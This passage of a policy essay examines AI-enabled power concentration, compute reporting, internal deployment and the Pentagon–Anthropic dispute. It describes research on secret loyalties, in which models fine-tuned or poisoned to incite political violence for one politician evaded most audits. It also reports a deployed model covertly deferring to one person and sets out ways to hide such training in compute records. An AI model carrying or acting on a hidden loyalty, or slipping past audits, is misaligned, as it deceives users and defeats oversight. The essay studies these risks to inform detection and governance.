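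In another scenario, a company seizes power without having the army as a customer. It automates its own research and then physical work, and comes to own a vast number of factories and robots. When the government moves to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make tiny drones to attack military and government leaders. Very few people would know this was happening, whereas building an army normally takes so many people and so long that somebody notices.

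Planting a loyalty in a model already works on a small scale. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one particular politician. They intended the models to do this only when a user already showed certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations with such users, and in at most 1% of conversations in which a different politician would have benefited. In ordinary conversations, they behaved almost exactly like the original models.

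*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case, in which one frontier model in public use systematically consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without users being told, though it isn't evidence of a plot.

Nobody has demonstrated the later steps, such as a loyalty that survives several generations of models. The LessWrong post predicts that plotters will wait until AI can do AI research, because a sophisticated loyalty would be hard to plant without that help, and further training might erase it.

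How much a company could do with its AI also depends on its lead over its rivals. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, notes that the top companies are now within a few months of one another. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. Police and armed forces might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

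In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous post from Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) is less worried about companies acting alone. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, and most of the rest involve a head of government. nonplus acknowledges that these are largely gut estimates, and rates the company routes low mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The 8% would therefore be too low if a company could build up its power unnoticed.

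### What compute records could show

Forethought wants developers to share information about "who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute". For sensitive uses, such as military work and AI research, trusted outsiders would get the details and the public would get an edited version. The aim is for someone to notice illegitimate use in time to intervene. The compute figures are the easiest part to check, so it matters how much outsiders could learn from them alone.

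Suppose a company has one million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. The fleet performs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

A plotter who used a fine-tuning run of 10²² FLOP to plant a loyalty in a model would need about 7,000 chip-hours, at 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour. That is 0.03% of the 24 million chip-hours the fleet provides in a day. A thousand chips could finish the run in seven hours.

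Even 10²² FLOP may be far more than a plotter needs. Lamerton and Roger trained their models on about 60,000 conversations. If the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, training the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 11 chip-hours. The table compares these runs with two much larger secret projects: training a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and running a million agents for three months, with ten on each chip as in the earlier example.

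| Secret job | Chip-hours | Share of one day's capacity | Share of a quarter's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning like Lamerton and Roger's | 11 | 0.00005% | Under 0.000001% |
| Fine-tuning with 10²² FLOP | 7,000 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| Training with 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 290% | 3% |
| A million agents for a quarter | 218 million | 10% each day | 10% |

A regulator who knows only the fleet's total compute would miss nearly all of this. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the whole fleet about three days, but the company could spread it over a quarter and use only 32,000 chips at a time. Outside estimates are much too rough to show that, since Epoch AI's range for OpenAI alone spans almost a million H100-equivalents. Even if the regulator knew the exact number of chips, the company could hide the run by reporting an average utilisation of 40% when the true figure was 41.3%.

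Chip totals do show which companies could act. A company with a million chips could train about 31 such models in a quarter, while a company with a thousand couldn't finish one in several years. A government that knew the totals could focus on a handful of companies and would notice if one of them started buying far more chips than the others.

Records of individual workloads could reveal a secret project. For each job, they might list who started it, which model it used, how many chips it ran on and for how long, and whether it was training or inference. An inspector could add up the computation in these records and compare the total with how much the fleet should have done. A company that left out the 10²⁶ FLOP run would have to explain 69 million missing chip-hours, which would be difficult if the rest of the records were accurate to within 1%.

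Small jobs are much easier to leave out of the records. If repairs keep 1% of the chips idle and the records don't account for it, 240,000 chip-hours a day go unexplained, about 35 times what the fine-tuning run of 10²² FLOP uses. If the plotter does list the run, it is one of many. A fleet whose jobs all took 7,000 chip-hours would run about 310,000 a quarter, and software that wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones would send an inspector about 3,100 false alarms.

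Neither compute totals nor workload records show what a job is for. Lamerton and Roger planted loyalties in AI models to study how to detect them, and a compute record of their work would look just like that of someone planting loyalties to seize power. Similarly, a record of a million agents running would not show whether they were designing medicines or drones.

A plotter may not need a separate compute job. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who plants a loyalty in a model by corrupting its training data. If the attacker slips poisoned examples into a run the company had already planned, the compute record needn't change. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that around 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A flexible loyalty takes more examples, but they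 could still be a small part of a large run's data.

Compute records are therefore nearly useless against secret loyalties, but they could help a good deal against exclusive access. One of Cotra's two proposals would make companies sell any model they use internally. An inspector with workload records could check whether many of a company's chips were running a model that nobody else could buy. The plotter could still use a small number of chips for strategic advice, but could not easily hide the million agents.

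This proposal conflicts with efforts to limit misuse. Anthropic could not have given Mythos Preview to selected defenders first if the law had required it to sell the model to everyone. Forethought suggests sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted outsiders, such as auditors and government institutes, instead of with one group or the whole public. Compute records could also help check this by showing whether the outsiders had the same model as the executives and enough compute to use it.

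Cotra also considers trying to keep several companies level, but worries that a close race would leave them less time for alignment. If alignment is easy, that objection is much weaker. Even then, nobody knows how to keep companies level on purpose.

Some concentrations of power wouldn't involve a secret project. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and people are content because they're getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Even a perfect record of their companies' compute use might contain nothing unusual.

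### Who can see how companies use AI internally?

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about internal deployment, the use of an AI system only within the company that developed it. Such a system may have weaker safeguards than a public product and more freedom to change code or run commands. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, fears that a company could use it to speed up its own research and gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing. If the company also lacked internal checks, a small group could use that power for a coup.

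Apollo Research recommends rules on who may use advanced internal systems, two internal bodies to oversee that use, and reports to selected staff and government agencies before internal deployment. It also recommends testing internal systems for hidden goals and preparing emergency plans with governments. Similarly, companies that handle hazardous chemicals or pathogens already have to follow safety rules, even if they never sell a product.

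Some AI laws already cover developers' internal use of their models, but only to a limited extent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, so the summaries might never mention a secret change in whom a model obeys. They also don't have to list the computing jobs a developer runs.

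Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must describe how the company uses the model, including any use in developing other models. That is closer to what Forethought wants. But the report is due when the model goes on the European market, so a company that keeps its best model to itself may not have to write one.

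The US federal duty to report large training runs and computing clusters lapsed along with the 2023 executive order, and federal agencies now rely on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials want to understand the models before they reach the market, so the tests may leave out models that are never released. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for reviewing models (Fortune, 2026), so the public can't tell whether reviewers look at internal use.

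The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this and make sure problems are fixed.

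The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to appoint the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to convene the board committee by the January date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

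Outside auditors could be an improvement, because they might see internal systems that no regulator sees. An auditor who interpreted "alignment" broadly could look for secret loyalties as well as technical faults. The auditor would need access to training data and records of internal jobs, but the commitments with deadlines include neither.

The accord is also weak against the people at the top of a company. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose sanctions. The reports go to a committee of the board, which is a reasonable safeguard against a disloyal engineer but a poor one against a chief executive who has enough votes to choose the board, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

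Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, the big cloud companies, didn't sign. They matter because a cloud provider has its own record of how many chips a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic used and when, which an inspector could compare with the developer's record. Google owns the chips that its AI researchers use, so there's no separate provider with a second record to check.

### What to combine with compute records

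A model audit could look for the loyalty itself, but questioning the model probably isn't enough. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their models. They found no sign of the loyalty when the auditor knew only that one might exist, or when the auditor also knew what triggered it. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the three main models.

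That is still useful to an auditor, who can ask many times and has a limited number of people to ask about. The LessWrong post estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates for a secret loyalty, such as company heads and senior officials, or 500 to 2,000 counting every insider with access to training systems. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned examples into much larger amounts of ordinary data, direct questions worked in at most 3% of answers, even when they named the politician.

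Checking the training data was more effective. An AI monitor could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though its precision fell as they became rarer. The obvious way to evade this check is to show the auditor clean data and leave out the training job that planted the loyalty.

Compute records would be more useful here if each entry also included a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from all the parameters that changes if any of them does. Forethought recommends taking one immediately after training and keeping copies in several safe places. If the fingerprint of the model in use doesn't match one from any job the auditor examined, someone has changed the model, even if the change took only 11 chip-hours. Fingerprints wouldn't expose poisoned data in an approved training run, so the auditor would still have to check the data.

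Whistleblowers can reveal what compute was used for, which compute records don't show. An engineer may know why a colleague fine-tuned a model, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. But whistleblowing becomes less reliable as AI replaces engineers, which is also when an executive could most easily plant a secret loyalty in a model. Forethought therefore suggests that AI systems should alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. This wouldn't work if the executive had a version of the model without that safeguard.

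It may be easier to watch the people who give the orders. The LessWrong post points out that a plotter who uses AI researchers has to tell them what to do, probably in plain language. A log of instructions to internal systems would be much easier to understand than the systems' work, and an inspector could match each large or unusual job to the instruction that started it. Someone other than the executive would need to keep a copy of the log, because the executive could otherwise delete entries.

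Governments can also buy AI from several independent suppliers and have the systems check one another's work. A plotter at one company is unlikely to have planted the same loyalty in its competitors' models, so those models may flag suspicious advice from the compromised one. Forethought warns that the suppliers may not be independent, because they might all have used the same company's AI to build their products. Records of which models each supplier used in development would help uncover this.

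Cross-checking also fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can judge its work. The LessWrong post calls this more likely than not. A government that tracked compute totals might get some warning if the leader was buying many more chips than its rivals. But if the lead came from AI that improved its own training methods, the number of chips might hardly change, and the government would have to test the company's internal models to detect the lead.

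## Does compute regulation protect the largest companies?

Rules that help governments watch the leading AI companies could also protect those companies from competition. This can happen through regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it should control. It can also happen by accident, because a rule that costs every company $1 million a year is trivial for Google but serious for a start-up.

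Critics worry that compliance costs small companies proportionally more, that newcomers can't get licences, that limits on open-weight models remove cheap competition, and that customer checks give big cloud companies power over their rivals. Different rules cause these problems, so a law can create one without the others.

### Compliance costs and training costs

Training-compute thresholds and reporting rules create fixed costs, because much of the compliance work is the same for a small developer as for a large one. There doesn't seem to be an official estimate of what California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act costs a developer. The EU's code of practice says only that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

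The most detailed estimate is an unofficial one from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, outside evaluators, and new systems for documentation and quality control. The table shows its results, with the compliance costs added up from its separate estimates.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips and other hardware | Total investment | Compliance | Compliance as share of investment |
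|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €19 million | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €192 million | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1.94 billion | €1.99 billion | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The critics are right that compliance costs fall more heavily on smaller training runs. As a share of investment, these costs are 19 times as large at 10²⁴ FLOP as at 10²⁶, but they are small even at 10²⁴.

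The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its estimate rests on a draft of the AI Act rather than the final law. The estimate also assumes that developers buy all their chips, which makes compliance look cheaper relative to development. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, so compliance would add around 15%. Adding the €41 million a year that The Future Society allowed for staff to that training cost lowers the figure to about 2%. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. At €30 million, compliance would add about 3%.

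In 2024 the US government proposed a narrower duty, requiring quarterly reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on very large computing clusters. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for at most 15 companies. That is 333 hours per company if there are 15, or about $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. SIIA (2024), a software trade group, replied that quarterly reporting takes considerably longer. Even ten times that amount would be about 1% of the $70 million that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP then cost in rented compute.

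New York also requires large developers to pay for the office that supervises them. California's law has no such fee, according to MultiState. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally. Each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. Charging in proportion to revenue would remove the larger company's advantage.

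### Who has to comply?

Both state laws apply most of their duties only to developers that cross the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that crosses the threshold still has to report serious safety incidents and publish a basic description of each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk or send the state any summary of risks from internal use.

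New York's law doesn't treat companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model as frontier developers, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A start-up that sells a legal assistant built on Claude therefore has no duties under the law, and neither does a professor at one of those universities who trains a model for research.

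Official statements support the reply that high thresholds burden only the largest firms. The US government described the companies its 2024 proposal would cover as "well-resourced technology companies", and the European Commission said that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. The main barrier to entry is the price of chips and data centres. The Future Society estimates that hardware makes up more than 97% of the investment at 10²⁶ FLOP. Abolishing the rules would save a newcomer €1.4 million, but it would still have to raise another €2 billion.

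The reply will become weaker if the thresholds stay fixed. If chips continue to improve by 49% a year in performance per dollar, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $9.5 million in 2029. A compliance cost of roughly $1.5 million would then equal 16% of the rental cost, up from 2%. In California and New York, the revenue test protects small companies from most of this burden. The EU's threshold has no such test, so it is more likely to burden small developers as training gets cheaper.

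The revenue test can also cover companies that hardly compete in AI. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a car maker that trains one large model could face the same duties as OpenAI.

### Licences and limits on open models

Waiting for a training licence could harm newcomers much more than the paperwork would. Suppose a start-up has rented 5,000 H100s at $3 an hour each and can't use them until a regulator approves its training run. A 90-day wait would cost it about $32 million. A large company could use the chips for something else in the meantime.

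None of the three laws with training-compute thresholds requires such a licence. New York's comes closest. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their fee. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to file one.

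Export licences are a more serious obstacle, at least outside the United States. Under the November chip rule, a Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for permission while an American competitor that files monthly reports builds a data centre nearby.

Thresholds don't forbid open releases either. The EU's code exempts developers of free and open-source models from its transparency duties unless the models pose systemic risk, according to interface, a European think tank. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. This would probably have affected open models most, because nobody can recall them after release. If such a ban removed the main low-cost alternative to closed models, it would protect incumbents far more than a reporting duty does.

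### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether customers intended to train a model covered by the bill. Such checks create a conflict of interest, because some of the biggest cloud companies develop AI themselves or own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose a start-up that competes with Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. To verify what the start-up is doing, Amazon has to find out whether the start-up is training a model and how large the run is. An unscrupulous manager at Amazon could pass this information to colleagues who handle the investment, or delay the start-up's order by calling it suspicious.

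Amazon already knows how many chips each customer rents, and it can usually refuse a customer without special legal authority. The checks would give it more detailed information and a respectable excuse for refusing customers. A regulator could reduce both dangers by deciding suspicious cases itself and forbidding cloud companies to use the information for anything else. A duty only to record customers' identities creates much less of a conflict.

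Customer checks can also hurt small cloud companies. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small or medium-sized, opposed the American proposal for identity checks. It called the proposal costly and its cost analysis flawed, and SIIA also warned of higher costs for smaller businesses. Both groups had an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable, since the proposal applied to foreign customers of any size. If small providers left the market, AI start-ups would depend even more on the largest ones. The high usage threshold that Egan and Heim propose would avoid most of this harm, because few small providers have a customer who rents thousands of chips.

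### Who lobbied for what

Support for these laws does not divide neatly by company size, although one might expect it to if they simply benefited large companies. Anthropic supported SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records, and so did Elicit, a much smaller AI company. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. A cynic would point out that complying with such a law costs those developers little and a newcomer more, but Anthropic also praised the exemptions for smaller companies.

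The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. One of their objections was that it focused on large developers, and they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. This is a fair point about safety, and the governor's expert working group had made it too. But applying the full duties to every developer above the compute threshold would have increased the burden on smaller competitors. The groups also wanted original developers not to be responsible for models that others had substantially modified, which matters particularly to companies that release their weights.

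The lobby group American Innovators Network argued in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that New York's RAISE Act would favour large incumbents and "crush small startups", partly because of the cost of external review. Legislators later dropped the requirement for outside auditors and added the revenue test, so the objection has little force against the final act.

ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta, one of the largest companies, declined to sign the EU's code, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act.

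A company can oppose a law that ends up protecting it, so none of this settles how the laws affect competition. Better evidence that they protect large companies would be fewer new developers near the threshold, or investors avoiding those developers because of the rules. It is too early to look for either, because SB 53 is less than a year old and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

The changes to SB 53 suggest that large companies may gain more from weak rules than from rules that exclude competitors. Before passing the bill, legislators removed the requirement for independent audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which helped medium-sized developers. SB 1047 had proposed fining a first offence up to 10% of the cost of the model's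 training compute, so the maximum fine would have been highest for the most expensive models.

### Competition law and public compute

Competition authorities could deal with some of the cloud companies' conflicts of interest directly. They could block an investment that gave a cloud company control of a leading developer, or stop a provider from reserving scarce chips for a developer it partly owns. But competition law doesn't make chips cheaper, and being large isn't in itself illegal. Cases can also take years, and the chips in dispute may be obsolete by then.

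Governments can also pay for compute and give others access to it. For *Computing Commons*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about such schemes. Some governments run general-purpose supercomputers, while others build clusters specifically for AI. India has also supported networks of smaller data centres and given out vouchers for commercial compute.

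Davies and Vipra warn that publicly funded AI clusters can entrench monopolies if governments don't also act to change the market. They also warn that vouchers may subsidise incumbents, since a start-up can spend its voucher on compute from a company like Amazon. They recommend keeping industry lobbyists out of the design of these schemes and considering conditions on who may use the compute. Most existing schemes serve researchers, so they help science more than competition.

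Scale is another problem for a public cluster. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take 32,500 H100s, which would cost nearly $1 billion. A cluster of that size could complete four such runs a year, which could keep a few independent developers going and let universities test large models. But it wouldn't come close to matching the leading companies, since Google owns about 150 times as much compute. SB 53 started work on a public cluster called CalCompute, and a report on its design and funding is due by January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

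Somebody also has to decide who gets the public chips. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that public provision moves the gatekeeping from investors to whoever writes the allocation rules. That may still be an improvement if the rules are public and applicants can appeal.

### Open models as competition

An open-weight model limits what a closed developer can charge. Any company with enough chips can offer the open model, so customers will pay much more for a closed one only if it is better or more convenient. Since open models trail the best closed ones by months, this competition is weakest for the newest capabilities, where a leading company's power is greatest.

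Lovén objects that open weights without public compute leave power with "whoever owns the GPUs". Someone who can download a model but has no suitable chips must rent them, perhaps from the same cloud companies that own stakes in closed developers. They can choose the model and the provider, but their money still goes to a chip owner.

The shortage is much worse in some countries than in others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud regions with graphics processors in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes still sees open models as one of the main ways poorer countries can gain some independence, because these countries can run smaller versions on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs. He argues that restricting open models would make these countries more dependent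 on a few foreign cloud companies.

Both arguments are partly right. A hospital in a country without a large data centre can run a small open model on a gaming graphics card, and no foreign company can switch it off. But as Gomes also points out, running a model cheaply doesn't give a country the means to train one. The country still depends on a foreign developer to publish the next version, and that developer may stop publishing once it has a lead worth protecting.

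Limits on open releases would harm competition less if governments based them on dangerous capabilities rather than training compute, because a ban on publishing any model above 10²⁵ FLOP would also remove harmless competitors.

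## Could a government use control of compute to entrench itself?

A government that can restrain the largest AI companies can also make them serve its own ends. Suppose a president gains authority to license, allocate or shut off large amounts of compute, perhaps under a law meant to stop terrorists. He quickly approves chips for companies that do what he wants and delays approval for the rest. The companies he favours supply unrestricted AI to the police, the intelligence services and the army. As AI takes over the work of officials and soldiers, fewer people are left who could refuse an illegal order, and eventually he can ignore a court or an election result.

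Control of compute helps a government entrench itself mainly by letting it pressure companies. A developer that rents a million H100s at $3 an hour pays $72 million a day. If a regulator froze those chips for a 90-day review and the developer still owed the rent, it would lose about $6.5 billion. It might also lose its place among the leading developers, who are only a few months apart. Most executives would probably sign a contract they disliked to avoid that, and the regulator might not even have to state the threat.

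The later steps don't depend on controlling other people's chips. The hypothetical system for reading 100 million people's messages needs about 7,000 H100s, which a government can buy. The US government employs roughly two million civilians. If AI agents could do all their work, and ten agents ran on each chip as in the earlier example, 200,000 H100s would be enough, which is 4% of what Google owns. The president would still need a capable model that doesn't refuse his orders, permission to deploy it and, for the army, robots that can replace soldiers.

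Forethought imagines a popular president who puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize his directives, with minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, but he keeps replacing people with AI. These systems could help him watch and censor his opponents, even if the army never used such systems itself. If he also wanted to use force, he might not need the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Afterwards, he could replace even the allies who helped him.

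Control of compute could still matter at this stage if a president used it to deny AI to other people. Courts, newspapers, state governments and opposition parties would find it harder to resist him if he had millions of AI agents and they couldn't run any themselves.

### What a US president can already do

No US law gives the president general authority over compute, but several laws cover parts of it.

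| Law | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requiring and refusing licences for exports of chips and other technology | Doesn't cover Americans' use of chips at home |
| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act (1962) | Tariffs on imports, including chips, for national security | The Commerce Department must investigate first |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking or regulating dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The president must declare an emergency over a threat largely from abroad |
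| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting government orders ahead of other customers' and allocating scarce goods and services | Must serve national defence, and Congress has to renew most of it periodically |
| Military supply-chain law (2010) | Excluding a supplier from sensitive military systems | The defence secretary must find that nothing less intrusive would do |

Presidents have already applied the first four of these laws to compute. Export controls limit chip sales to China, and a Section 232 tariff applies to some chips sold there. The 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs, and the proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers relied on emergency economic powers.

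The checks on these powers vary. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review, so a company refused a licence has little recourse unless it can argue that the refusal was unconstitutional. Congress can end a declared emergency, but the president can veto the attempt. Courts sometimes intervene, as in 1952, when the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it. A president who wanted to shut down an American company's data centre out of spite would face a similar obstacle.

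Export law can still greatly affect a company's domestic business. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to foreign nationals, but to comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone.

A duty to report training runs would therefore add little to a president's coercive power, although he would learn from the reports which companies to watch. A domestic licensing system would add a great deal, because it would let officials stop an American company from using chips it already has.

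### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has already tried to force an AI company to drop limits on the use of its models. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

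On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide its models without the limits. Lin pointed out that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

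Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and some cut off access the same day. Hegseth forbade every company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Neither order mentioned compute, but Hegseth's could have deprived Anthropic of much of its compute. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, and Amazon and Google, two of its main suppliers, also work for the Pentagon. A president can therefore threaten a developer's access to compute without any law about compute, if the developer depends on companies that want government contracts.

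Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the Pentagon had labelled it a risk under two laws. In California, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond and had exceeded its powers under the supply-chain law. Strong evidence supported her findings. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models, and Anthropic couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it.

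The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential, and in April it declined to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the contract allowed, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals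 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work, while the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. The government's appeal against the California preliminary injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

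The government's side also has a reasonable argument. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes part of military systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a poor one for stopping a defence contractor's accountants from using Claude.

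"Lawful" is also a weak limit when the law is out of date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He objected to autonomous weapons partly because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for them. If alignment were easy, that objection would largely disappear. Anthropic would then have to refuse on political grounds alone, which would make AFPI's complaint about a private veto harder to answer.

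None of this proves that Trump or Hegseth was trying to entrench himself. A president who wanted to stay in power illegally would want AI without limits on surveillance, but so might one who resented a supplier's conditions. Anthropic also kept its two restrictions, and a judge intervened within a month. Congress may close part of the gap. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), the summer version of next year's defence bill would stop the Pentagon from labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

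### Bargaining over chip licences

Export licensing gives a president more direct control over compute, and Trump has used it to raise money. By late 2025 his administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to vetted Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that Trump had personally negotiated the figure. Trump asked for 50% and Huang offered 15%, a difference of $3.5 billion on $10 billion of sales.

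The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects money on chip sales to China through an import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for a security review before they go to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* examines whether this is legal. World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China* quotes Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, as saying the tariff seemed "designed solely to create a legal mechanism to tax Nvidia sales to China".

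The H200 deal's tariffs are a poor source of political money, because they go to the Treasury and Congress decides how to spend them. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) also reports that very few of the chips had reached China by July. The personal bargaining is more worrying, because a chip company has a strong reason not to annoy the president if the terms of its licence depend on a conversation with him. But the H200 deal provides no evidence that he rewarded political support or refused licences to opponents, which would be needed to show entrenchment.

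The officials who run the system also appear to be under pressure. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. When BIS issued its November rule on remote access to chips, it disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written.

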